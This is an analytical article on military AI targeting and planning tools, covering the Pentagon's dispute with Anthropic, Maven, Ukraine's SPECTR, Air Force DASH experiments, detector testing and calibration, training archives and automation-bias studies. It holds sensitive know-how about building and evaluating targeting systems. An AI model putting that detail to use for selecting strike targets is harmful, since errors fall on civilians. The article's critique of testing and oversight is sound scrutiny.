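The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful purposes", but the company refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Harris and Cho quote Anthropic as saying that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough for such weapons. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

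Claude was so closely built into Maven that removing it took longer than the six months Hegseth allowed. Anthropic sued, and on 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation and permanently blocked it, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, MeriTalk reported. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two to one. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* reports that a Pentagon spokesperson then said the department had stopped using Anthropic's products.

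In the latest, narrower statement, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or supply-chain activities, which leaves room for other uses. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays the interview. Michael also said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader ban than the two exceptions the company describes.

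Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, says models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia have replaced Claude without disrupting operations (Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). A new model can produce different false details and omit different caveats, even if the interface looks the same, so tests of Maven with Claude are weak evidence of how Maven performs now. Anyone investigating a strike would need to know which model was running that day. Anthropic's chief executive said in June that he did not know whether Claude had played a part in the strike on the school in Minab.

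Sankar also claimed that planning a day of 1,000 strikes used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. That is 14.4 seconds per strike. He sells the system, and he may have left out work that others do before and after. But if his figure covers the whole job, one person cannot have examined the evidence for each target.

### A plausible link and a tested one

Some software looks for connections between reports that a person wouldn't think to read together. In February 2026 Colonel Jeff Pickler, who commands the US Army's 2nd Multi-Domain Task Force, described such a system after Dynamic Front, an exercise with NATO allies in Europe. In his example, AI connected shipping reports, a local power outage and a fertiliser delivery, which together might suggest that missiles were being fuelled. He said the gain was "minutes instead of months", because the software keeps track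 of details across thousands of reports. Business News Orange County's *US Army leaders say soldiers are drowning in so much battlefield data* (2026) reposts the Business Insider report.

Some fertilisers contain chemicals that can also go into rocket propellant, so the link is plausible. But Business Insider described "missile fueling activity", while Dagens described "potential rocket fuel activity". Fuelling a missile and producing its fuel are separate activities that take place in different locations and leave different traces, so staff would have to decide which they suspected before they could test it. Neither outlet reports that anyone checked the link or makes clear whether the events were real or an illustration.

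Chance alone can produce such a pattern. Suppose a country has 2,000 districts. In a given week, 30 per cent receive fertiliser, 10 per cent have a power cut and 5 per cent appear in an unusual shipping report. If these events are unrelated, all three will coincide in about three districts every week. If one more district is fuelling missiles and shows the same signs, the software flags four districts, and only one of the flags is correct. Those odds are good enough to justify sending a drone to all four districts, but far too poor to justify attacking any of them.

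The risk grows if the software searches for any striking combination of events instead of one that somebody specified in advance. A hundred kinds of event can form 161,700 groups of three. The events in some of these groups will coincide by chance, and a language model can write a convincing explanation for almost any such coincidence.

To test the link, analysts would first settle on the rule, then count how often the same three events coincide in places known to have no missiles. They would also look for evidence that should exist only if the suspicion is right. Tanker lorries and new guards at a closed site would support the suspicion, while fertiliser spread on the fields a fortnight later would count against it.

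The Army's published milestone for this system is a different kind of test, in which the AI would have to reach 90 to 95 per cent agreement with humans on 100 target sets. That would not show how often the AI is right. Suppose the people get 80 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and the software agrees with them on 90. The software could then get anywhere from 70 right, if the people were right in all ten disagreements, to 90 right, if they were wrong in all ten. To find out how accurate the software is, the Army needs an exercise in which the organisers know the correct answers.

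The system was still in beta testing, and people reviewed its output at several stages. But according to Wright's transcript, *Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Carpenter* (2026), Pickler expected a European war to require processing more than 1,500 targets a day, and intended many of the processes to be fully automated by the next exercise. If the system agreed with people on 90 to 95 per cent of 1,500 targets, it would disagree with them on 75 to 150 a day, and nobody would notice unless people also judged the same targets.

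### SPECTR and forecasts of enemy moves

SPECTR, the Ukrainian platform that several combat units are testing, fits more than one row of the table. It is meant to find patterns, recommend plans, automate headquarters work, and help staff select courses of action and predict possible enemy moves, according to the defence ministry statement in Censor.NET's *Defence Ministry developing SPECTR AI platform* (2026). 24 Kanal's *Україна створює ШІ, який намагатиметься передбачати дії противника* (2026) reports that SPECTR is meant to find recurring patterns in data from drones, intelligence, ground units and other sensors. The article adds that the ministry intends it as a tool for soldiers, with no authority to decide on the use of weapons.

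The ministry's announcement, as Censor.NET, 24 Kanal, UNN and UNITED24 Media reported it, gives no accuracy figure. Several units are testing the software, but that doesn't show whether its predictions come true. A single percentage for the whole platform would also mean little, because a program can format headquarters reports perfectly and still be bad at predicting attacks.

An accuracy figure for forecasts is useful only with a baseline. If the enemy attacks a sector on six nights out of 30, a program that predicts "no attack" every night is right 80 per cent of the time. SPECTR would have to beat both that program and the rule that tomorrow will be like today. Its probabilities also need a calibration check, as a detector's confidence scores do.

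Acting on a forecast can make it impossible to tell whether the forecast was right. Suppose the software predicts an attack, the defenders bring up reserves and no attack comes. The forecast may have been wrong, or the enemy may have seen the reserves and cancelled. Units can avoid this problem during testing by storing forecasts without looking at them and later comparing them with what happened.

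Marichka, the separate Ukrainian planning aid, calculates the ratio of forces, estimates losses and models courses of action on an interactive map. TechRadar reports that Marichka's developers want to cut the time needed for brigade-level planning decisions from between six and 12 hours to minutes. Staff can at least compare its loss estimates with the actual losses.

### When forecasts depend on where drones fly

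Forecasting software learns from what sensors have recorded, and drones record only what they fly over. Suppose an army sends drones on 90 flights over sector A and 10 over sector B, and each flight finds 0.5 vehicles on average. The map will show 45 detections in A and five in B. Software trained on these raw counts will predict nine times as much activity in A, although flights over both sectors found vehicles at the same rate.

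If commanders follow the forecast, they send more drones to A, which produces more detections there and seems to confirm the forecast. In the second week below, they move five flights from B to A while the enemy doubles the number of vehicles in B.

| | Flights | Vehicles found per flight | Detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1, sector A | 90 | 0.5 | 45 |
| Week 1, sector B | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Week 2, sector A | 95 | 0.5 | 47.5 |
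| Week 2, sector B | 5 | 1.0 | 5 |

The raw count for B stays at five, so it doesn't show the enemy's build-up. A now appears 9.5 times as active as B, although B is actually twice as active per flight and the detector has worked equally well throughout. Records of drone hits have the same bias, since crews can hit only what they can find and reach.

The simplest correction is to divide detections by flights, which gives 0.5 for both sectors in the first week and shows the change in the second. If flights differ in length, height or weather, it is better to divide by hours of usable video per square kilometre. But a rate based on five detections is uncertain, because chance alone would often move the count up or down by two. The true rate in B could easily be 0.6 or 1.4.

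Dividing by flights also can't correct for why the crews flew. If they visit B only after someone has reported a vehicle there, B's rate will be too high.

A commander can guard against the loop by reserving some flights, say ten in every hundred, for areas chosen at random or areas where the forecast predicts little activity. These flights will probably find less if the forecast is good, but they are needed to test it. It is unclear from the published accounts of SPECTR whether it corrects for uneven drone coverage. A unit testing it could compare the forecast with a map of recent flights. If the two look almost the same, the software may be predicting where the army's own drones go.

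### The Air Force's machine-written plans

The US Air Force has published more about software that recommends courses of action than most other users have. In 2025 it ran three experiments in Las Vegas under the name DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In the second and third, six companies and one military team built tools for a specific planning task. The Air Force then compared the tools with crews who worked without them.

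| Experiment | Task | People alone | With software | Result the Air Force reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Identify possible, permissible and desirable actions against an object | No time given | Seven times as fast | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH 2 | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Accuracy "on par" with people |
| DASH 3 | Write courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under one minute | 97% workable for the best tool, 48% for people |

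The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that in DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. It also mentions a case in which 70 per cent of recommendations were valid, and says that one adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 90 of every 300 solutions would be invalid, and an officer who spent a minute checking each of the 300 would need five hours to find them.

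Showing the commander only three plans avoids that queue. If each had an independent 70 per cent chance of being valid, at least one would be valid 97 per cent of the time. But plans from one program often share a mistake. Major General Robert Claude, who took part in the project, described software that proposed an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. A program that ignores cloud may get all three plans wrong. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Claude said that not all the plans were completely viable and that people would have to check them for the foreseeable future. He blamed the problems partly on developers having only two weeks to build the tools.

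The most striking result came from DASH 3, where the best AI tool scored 97 per cent and people in general scored 48 per cent. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, presents this as evidence that AI could improve accuracy as well as speed. But comparing the best tool with people in general exaggerates the difference. Henley gives no average for the other tools, and a fairer comparison would include the best human team.

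The Air Force itself judged which plans were "viable and tactically valid", and Henley does not say whether the judges knew which ones came from software. Nobody carried out the plans, so "valid" here means that the judges thought a plan could work.

Ohlund gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems under time pressure. Participants had to absorb about 20 pages of new material, and some forgot or misremembered it. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. At a real command post, reports arrive late, contradict one another and use different formats, and somebody would have to repeat that preparation each time.

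The organisers saw no invented details in DASH 3, but the tools worked from a prepared set of documents. Ohlund still warned that language models may not be trained on military jargon and acronyms. Weather had caused errors in DASH 2, but the DASH 3 simulation did not fully include it, and people added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

None of the companies' six tools was ready for operational use. Writing courses of action is also only one of the Air Force's 13 steps for developing a plan it can execute. If each step were done correctly 97 per cent of the time, and errors were independent and uncorrected, only about two-thirds of plans would be free of mistakes.

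## Testing the system before soldiers depend on it

Suppose a brigade is about to receive detection software for the sector around the farm. It needs to know how well the software will work there this winter with the brigade's own drones and analysts. Results from other footage are weak evidence of that, because a change in the images can ruin a detector's accuracy without lowering its confidence scores.

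### A model that was confidently wrong

In the best-known example, the US Air Force tested an experimental target-recognition model. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer, described the test in 2021, and Defense One reported his account in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The model did well on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The model was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence score was 90 per cent.

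Simpson was describing a test, although Military Times later described the result as the model's accuracy "in real conditions". The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so we can't tell from his account which change reduced accuracy the most. He blamed the training data, and did not think the Air Force should give up on such models.

An analyst who trusted the reported 90 per cent accuracy would have expected ten wrong labels in every hundred, when 75 were wrong. Raising the alert threshold would not have helped much if the wrong labels scored as high as the right ones. The model would have been less dangerous if it had reported its actual accuracy of 25 per cent, because staff would have known to check everything.

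Detectors have improved since that model, but they still fail when conditions change. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three detectors of different designs on aerial pictures of people, taken in clear daylight for search-and-rescue research. They used software to add rain, smoke, dust, glare, blur or darkness to the pictures, each at three strengths. They set each detector's threshold on clear pictures and then kept it fixed, as a crew in the field would. The table shows results for one detector, YOLOv11, at the greatest strength, on drone video frames of actors playing injured or lost people.

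| Condition | People found |
|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 89% |
| Rain | 86% |
| Glare on water | 67% |
| Smoke | 39% |
| Dust | 6% |
| Low light | 0% |

The average across the study's nine conditions at this strength is 36 per cent, which would badly mislead crews flying in rain or dust. None of the three detectors found anyone at the lowest light level, which corresponds to a dim dusk rather than full darkness.

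Because this darkness was simulated, Vinaykumar and Kamasani also ran the detector on 300 real night pictures. It found two of the 759 people in them. Unlike the training pictures, these showed city streets, which probably explains some of the misses. An operator would have seen an almost empty screen and no sign that the software had stopped working.

Research on self-driving cars supports the same conclusion. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a study in which developers set a detector's thresholds on familiar street scenes and then tested it on another set of scenes. Most of the detector's errors were missed objects.

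### Planning the test

Testers first write down what the software is for and which errors would do the most harm. For software that checks whether a yard is empty before an attack, the worst error is failing to detect someone who is there.

Testers then set pass marks, before anyone has seen a result. The truck detector might have to find at least 70 per cent of military trucks by day and 50 per cent by night, with no more than ten alerts an hour, the most that one analyst can check at six minutes each. If testers set the marks afterwards, they will be tempted to choose ones the software has already met.

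Test footage should match the place, season, camera and enemy the brigade expects. Two seasons, day and night, two cameras, and vehicles with and without nets make 16 conditions, so filming 100 vehicles in each means filming 1,600 in all. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a paper on detecting drones, notes that bad-weather footage is particularly costly to collect and label. A brigade that can't film everything can start with the most likely and most dangerous conditions, and tell its analysts not to rely on the software in the others.

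Simulated weather helps developers find a weakness but is much less useful for proving that they have fixed it. Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained their detectors further on moderately darkened pictures, and YOLOv11 then found 19 per cent of people at the lowest light level instead of none. On the real night pictures, it found four people instead of two.

Testers must also keep their footage away from the developers. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs American operational tests of AI, requires an independent test set that shares no items with the training data. The test set should include unfamiliar and erroneous inputs as well as typical ones.

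Testers assign all the frames from a flight to either the training set or the test set. If frame 1,000 were in the training set and frame 1,001 in the test set, the model would be tested on a picture nearly identical to one it had trained on, and its score would be too high. A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because developers who see their score after every change will gradually fit the model to that footage. Testers therefore need to keep adding flights that nobody has used.

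Testers should report false alarms and misses for each condition, at the threshold the brigade will use. In the search-and-rescue study, glare on water raised one detector's false alarms from 33 to 655 on the same set of 862 pictures, enough to hide the real finds. Reporting only misses might have made the detector look acceptable, because it still found 63 per cent of people.

### Checking the confidence scores

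To check calibration, testers group the detector's labels by score and count how many in each group are correct. For example, they might check 800 labels from flights over the brigade's sector.

| Confidence score | Labels checked | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60–0.69 | 200 | 94 | 47% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 200 | 112 | 56% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 200 | 130 | 65% |
| 0.90–1.00 | 200 | 150 | 75% |

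In this example, the truck's score of 0.81 corresponds to about a 65 per cent chance that the label is right. Developers can correct the display to show 65 per cent. They need to repeat the check for snow, night and each camera, because a score that means 65 per cent in August may mean 30 per cent in January.

Correcting a detector's confidence scores does not help it find the vehicles it missed. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* also describes work by Kuzucu and colleagues on street scenes with added fog, where recalibration made the scores better reflect the detector's actual accuracy, but the detector still located objects less accurately than in clear air. The paper adds that thresholds chosen on familiar footage do not guarantee a particular miss rate in new conditions.

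Some newer methods are designed to recognise unfamiliar input as it arrives. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) records typical patterns in a detector's internal signals for each class of object, then measures how far a new scene departs from them. On driving data with ten kinds of camera and laser-scanner faults, the method gave better-calibrated results than the alternatives tested. Those results are averaged over 12 thresholds, but a military unit uses only one, so it would have to repeat the measurement at that threshold on its own video.

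### How many trials are enough

Suppose the software identifies 100 vehicles in a test and gets every one right. Its true error rate could still be about 3 per cent. If it were 3 per cent, the chance of seeing no errors in 100 independent trials would be 0.97 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 5 per cent. Statisticians therefore call 3 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound. For n trials without an error, the bound is the error rate p that solves:

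(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, p is close to 3 divided by n.

| Trials without an error | Error rate that is still possible (95% bound) | Errors this would mean in 1,000 similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 100 | 3% | 30 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound. But a commander who will use the software on 1,000 vehicles can't rule out 30 wrong identifications from 100 perfect trials. A single error in those 100 trials would raise the bound to about 4.7 per cent. If testers spread the 100 trials evenly over the 16 conditions above, each condition gets about six. Six perfect trials in snow at night are still consistent with an error rate as high as 39 per cent in that condition.

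The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, but frames from one flight are nearly identical, so a detector that is right about the first will probably be right about the next 99.

Survey statisticians use a simple formula for this. If n frames come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, the frames are worth this many independent trials:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

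If results from the same flight have a correlation of 0.5, 100 frames from one flight count as about two independent trials, and a perfect score would still be consistent with an error rate as high as 78 per cent. If the 100 frames came from five flights, 20 from each, they would count as between nine and ten trials, and that upper limit would fall to about 27 per cent. Testers cannot estimate the correlation from a test with no errors, so the cautious course is to count each flight as one trial. Even separate flights may need to be grouped as one trial if they filmed the same parked truck on the same afternoon.

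Training archives need the same scrutiny. According to RBC-Ukraine, Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the country's millions of labelled frames came from tens of thousands of combat flights. If there were 50,000 flights, a set of 5 million frames would average 100 per flight. That is still an extraordinary variety of footage, but a hundredth of what there would be if every frame came from a different flight.

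### What the Ukrainian archives contain

Avengers Labs holds those 5 million labelled frames. *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, published by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, lists military targets among the contents but no civilian cars, tractors or people, although the archive may contain them. Companies can't download the footage, so an outside tester depends on the ministry to say which flights a model has already trained on.

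Brave1 Dataroom is less useful for a system that looks for trucks. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* describes datasets of visual and thermal images of aerial targets, especially Shahed-type attack drones. The datasets do cover different weather, times of day and sensors, and companies can use them to both train and test models.

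Enabled Intelligence, an American company that prepares data for military AI, offers more than 500,000 hours of drone video from Ukraine to approved users there, in the United States and in other NATO countries. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine gives allies thousands of hours of battlefield footage* (2026) reports that the company has labelled and checked all of it, but will not name its sources. This makes it hard for a buyer to tell whether the footage overlaps with another archive, so the buyer may test a model on flights it was trained on. The company's founder, Peter Kant, said the footage has "every weather condition, every terrain type". It may cover nearly all the weather and terrain found in Ukraine, but that leaves out deserts, jungle and the open sea.

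Britain signed an agreement on 24 August 2026 that gives it access to the Avengers data. A defence source told Janes that the country was considering using the data "for decision support and target identification functions" (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*). Ukrainian footage would be a strong start for training, but British forces in Estonia or Norway would still need to run their own test flights with British cameras.

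### How labels go wrong

Labellers can draw a box around each vehicle by hand or correct boxes proposed by an existing model. Correcting is much faster, but labellers may accept a proposed box too readily or overlook a vehicle that the model missed. If testers then treat those labels as correct, a new detector scores higher for repeating the old model's mistakes and lower for finding vehicles the old model missed.

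The size of the Enabled Intelligence archive suggests that people did not draw most of its labels by hand. Taking one frame per second from 500,000 hours of footage gives 1.8 billion frames. At 30 seconds each, labelling them would take 15 million hours, a year's work for about 7,500 people. Either software did much of the labelling, or people labelled only some of the frames or gave each clip a single label. UNITED24 Media's *500,000 Hours of Ukraine Combat Footage Are Now Training the Next Generation* reports that the collection is meant to save developers from validating footage manually. A buyer should still check a random sample of the collection before using it in a test.

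Labels can include facts that aren't in the picture, for example when a labeller writes "enemy vehicle" because a crew later struck the truck. Other labels are guesses about a shape ten pixels long. Testers can measure how often labellers disagree by having two people label the same frames separately. If they disagree about 8 per cent of vehicles, a two-point difference between two detectors' scores may come from the labelling. The most reliable test labels come from an exercise in which the organisers parked the vehicles themselves and know what each one is.

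An archive of strikes also leaves out the cases where crews rightly held fire. Suppose crews examine 600 military and 400 civilian vehicles, and strike 500 of the military ones and, by mistake, ten of the civilian ones. A program that calls every vehicle "enemy" would score 98 per cent on the archive of 510 struck vehicles, or 100 per cent if nobody had corrected the labels on the ten mistakes. On all 1,000 vehicles the crews examined, it would score 60 per cent, because it would call all 400 civilian vehicles enemy.

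The drone news site DroneXL reports that Ukraine's archive also includes surveillance video. This may contain some of the missing cases, but they help only if somebody has labelled them. In the truck case, the 08:25 pass that showed two people loading vegetables is the kind of footage a tester needs, but staff will probably lose it unless they record why the commander ruled the truck out. An army can also film markets, farm traffic and ambulances for testing. Footage of military vehicles that no crew noticed is harder to add, because nobody knows which recordings show them.

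### Testing the whole chain with its users

A detector that passes tests on recorded video can still fail at a command post. Suppose it finds 70 per cent of vehicles, analysts confirm 90 per cent of those, 95 per cent of the confirmed vehicles appear close enough to their real position, and reports of 80 per cent of those reach the commander in time. The commander then gets timely, accurate reports of only 48 per cent of the vehicles. Multiplying these rates gives a rough estimate, because a hard-to-see vehicle may be more likely to fail at each step, whereas a full exercise measures the overall rate directly.

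The Department of Defense manual requires testers to assess the model together with the rest of the system and its users. Testers must examine whether users can predict what the software will do, and whether they recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. An exercise could include a night when the detector has stopped finding anything, to measure how long staff take to notice.

Some problems appear only when soldiers use a system, and they wouldn't lower a detector's score. The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2), which brings more than 40 applications together in one interface, had several. During a week of simulated battle at Fort Irwin in California in summer 2026, some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the system because of connection problems, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Others kept maps on whiteboards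 because they were still learning to use their tablets. An earlier version had made troops type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles.

Testers need to repeat their tests after every model update, because an update can raise overall recall while lowering it in one condition. Suppose a test set has 800 vehicles filmed by day and 200 by night. The old model finds 580 of the day vehicles and 120 of the night ones, or 70 per cent overall. The new model finds 660 by day and 80 by night, which raises overall recall to 74 per cent but cuts night recall from 60 to 40 per cent. Vinaykumar and Kamasani saw a similar trade-off after giving detectors extra training on dark pictures. One detector lost more than three percentage points of recall in 17 of 24 other conditions, while another didn't lose that much in any of them.

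Maven's team once updated a model six times in about eight days, and no staff could run a full exercise that often. A staff could test each update automatically on the recorded footage and save exercises with users for larger changes. The manual calls for as much automation as possible, early detection of changes in the incoming data, and the ability to go back to an earlier version.

### The Army's memo on access and logging

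On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed an internal memo on the NGC2 prototype. Anduril, an American defence company, was building it with Palantir, Microsoft and others under a $100 million contract. Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, reports that any authorised user could open all applications and data, regardless of clearance, and that the system did not log what users did. "We cannot control who sees what," Chiulli wrote. The prototype also ran third-party applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 serious flaws, and three others each had more than 200 flaws awaiting review.

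The missing log affects more than secrecy. Without it, staff can't tell who moved the truck's symbol or changed its label, or when. Testers can't tell whether a wrong symbol came from the software or a user, and an investigator can't establish what a commander's staff saw before a strike.

Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already resolved the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, which could be true even if the combined system was unsafe. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the memo was part of a process for sorting and reducing such weaknesses. Pomerleau reports in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that the Army told Breaking Defense it had mitigated the risks. But the memo also described a rush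 to add capabilities without real oversight, which software patches alone would not fix.

The Washington Times (2025) reported that in December 2025 Congress was considering withholding half of the programme's funds until it had proof that the system worked. By August 2026 Army officials had told Axios that every application went through code scans and risk assessments, and that monitoring tools had automatically isolated one that behaved oddly in a recent test. These steps address the unassessed applications, but the officials did not say in their published remarks whether the system now logs what each user does.

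### Who tests independently

In the United States, each armed service has its own operational test agency, and a Pentagon office called the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the tests of major systems. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 45 people, 30 civilian and 15 military. A defence official told DefenseScoop that it had employed 94 people before the order, 82 of them civilians. Hegseth said the cuts would save $300 million a year and remove redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025).

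*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, gives figures that add up to 89 authorised civilian posts at the office in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The office has therefore recovered about a quarter of the posts it lost. Its oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, and GAO gives several reasons for this besides the loss of staff. Even with the shorter list, the office had nearly four programmes for each civilian post in January 2026, compared with three before the cuts.

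The remaining staff also lost outside help. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* reported that the office's work at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a Pentagon-funded research centre, stopped after Hegseth's order. According to Legis1's summary of GAO's findings, the stoppage disrupted access to test data for about two months, and some staff took on programmes outside their expertise. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says the office kept providing rigorous, independent evaluations. That may be true of the programmes it examined, but its list had 92 fewer programmes than before.

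The Ukrainian centre that developed DELTA also built Avengers Labs, and the ministry that runs both publishes the detection rate of 70 per cent. In its public statements, the ministry names no outside tester. Independent checks need not be expensive. Vinaykumar and Kamasani carried out theirs at a high school, on one consumer graphics card, and released the code. They could do this because the pictures and detectors were public, but a tester of military software needs an army's permission to use its pictures and detectors.

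The American manual also excludes generative AI until test methods mature, so its procedures cover detectors and similar models but not the language models in the Maven Smart System. In March 2026, according to Military Times, the deputy defence secretary made Maven an official programme and pushed for all the armed services to adopt it by September.

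## Reviewing the machine's output: relying on it too much or too little

Tests before fielding can measure how often a brigade's software is wrong, but they can't show whether it is wrong about a particular truck on an analyst's screen. Armies leave that judgement to human reviewers, and officials cite the review when asked about mistakes. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, did so in February 2024, after AI had helped to find targets for more than 85 American air strikes in Iraq and Syria. "Every step that involves AI has a human checking in at the end," she said in Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*, adding that it tends to be "pretty obvious when something is off".

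Some errors are obvious, such as a tank detected in the middle of a lake, but a farm truck labeled "military truck" with a score of 0.81 is harder to spot. Whether the reviewer catches it depends on what she can look at, how much time she has, and how much she already trusts the software.

### What a useful check requires

A reviewer who sees only a map symbol, a label and a score has nothing to check them against, so she can only decide whether to trust the software. She needs the original video at full resolution, including the seconds before and after the detection. A small still image of the truck would show her much the same blurred shape that the detector got wrong.

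The reviewer also needs information that the software did not have, such as a patrol's report, a list of local market days or a view from another side. In the truck case, a second pass at 08:25 showed the vegetables, which she could not have seen in the 06:40 video however long she studied it. Being able to request another flight therefore helps a reviewer much more than having an extra minute.

Finally, the reviewer must be free to reject nominations. If accepting one takes a single click and rejecting it takes a written explanation, a reviewer with a long queue will accept more of them. She will also accept more if her superiors count approvals per shift. A unit can use its own logs to check for this by comparing the share of nominations that reviewers accept with the share that testers found to be correct. If 60 nominations in 100 are correct and reviewers accept 95, at least 35 of those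 they accept are wrong.

### Too much trust and too little

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of automation bias. A person makes an error of commission by acting on a machine's wrong advice, and an error of omission by failing to act because the machine raised no alert. An analyst makes the first error if she approves the farm truck, and the second if she assumes that a wood is empty because the screen shows no boxes.

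A machine and its users can both contribute to the same accident. In 2003, failures in the American Patriot air-defence missile's automated tracking and friend-or-foe identification helped cause two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) notes that the units' established practice was to default to the automated settings. The crews may have been following that practice, in which case retraining individuals would not have removed the cause.

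Algorithm aversion can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgement. A reviewer of drone video who dismisses a correct warning that a person is in the yard may get that person killed, and one who dismisses a correct report of a missile launcher may leave it free to fire.

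Distrust of a machine counts as aversion only if the machine is a better guide than human judgment. Most detections from Maven's first detectors were wrong, so the special operators in Somalia who disconnected them may have been right to do so.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to such advice with about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they completed ten more rounds, with either seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft. In most of these rounds, they then received advice that the survey attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

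People who knew least about AI changed their answer 20 per cent of the time after receiving advice from the AI. Those with some background did so 25 per cent of the time, and those with the most did so 16 per cent of the time. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that beginners are wary of AI, people with a little knowledge are overconfident in it, and people with more knowledge are more selective.

But some participants changed from a wrong answer to a right one, so a changed answer is not necessarily a mistake. Many had little to lose by changing, since on average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance. The rates of changed answers also include rounds in which the advice agreed with the participant. Random advice contradicts a yes-or-no answer about half the time, so participants changed their answers in roughly 40 per cent of disagreements at the lowest level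 of background, 50 per cent at the peak and 32 per cent at the highest.

The survey also described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in training. People followed the human more often than the AI when the advisers were well tested, but followed the AI more often when they were still in training. An army that gives soldiers an unfinished program should therefore not assume that telling them so will make them careful.

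### The same test at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the test to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 completed the test for a small grade bonus. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The main result comes from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 per cent), and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent). These percentages understate the risk of being misled by wrong advice, because the advice was correct in about half of all these easier rounds. In a statistical model limited to rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the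 public.

Even these figures include people whose first answer was wrong. During practice, cadets got 77 per cent of answers right and the public 52 per cent. If they were as accurate in the easier rounds, cadets abandoned about 11 per cent of the right answers that the AI disputed, and the public about 35 per cent.

The cadets did better, but the study can't show that military training was the reason, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. Members of the public took the survey in 2022, before AI chatbots became common, and the cadets took it three years later. The cadets were also volunteers at a single academy, mostly men, and better at recognising the aircraft. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI, but they couldn't adjust for the three-year gap between the surveys.

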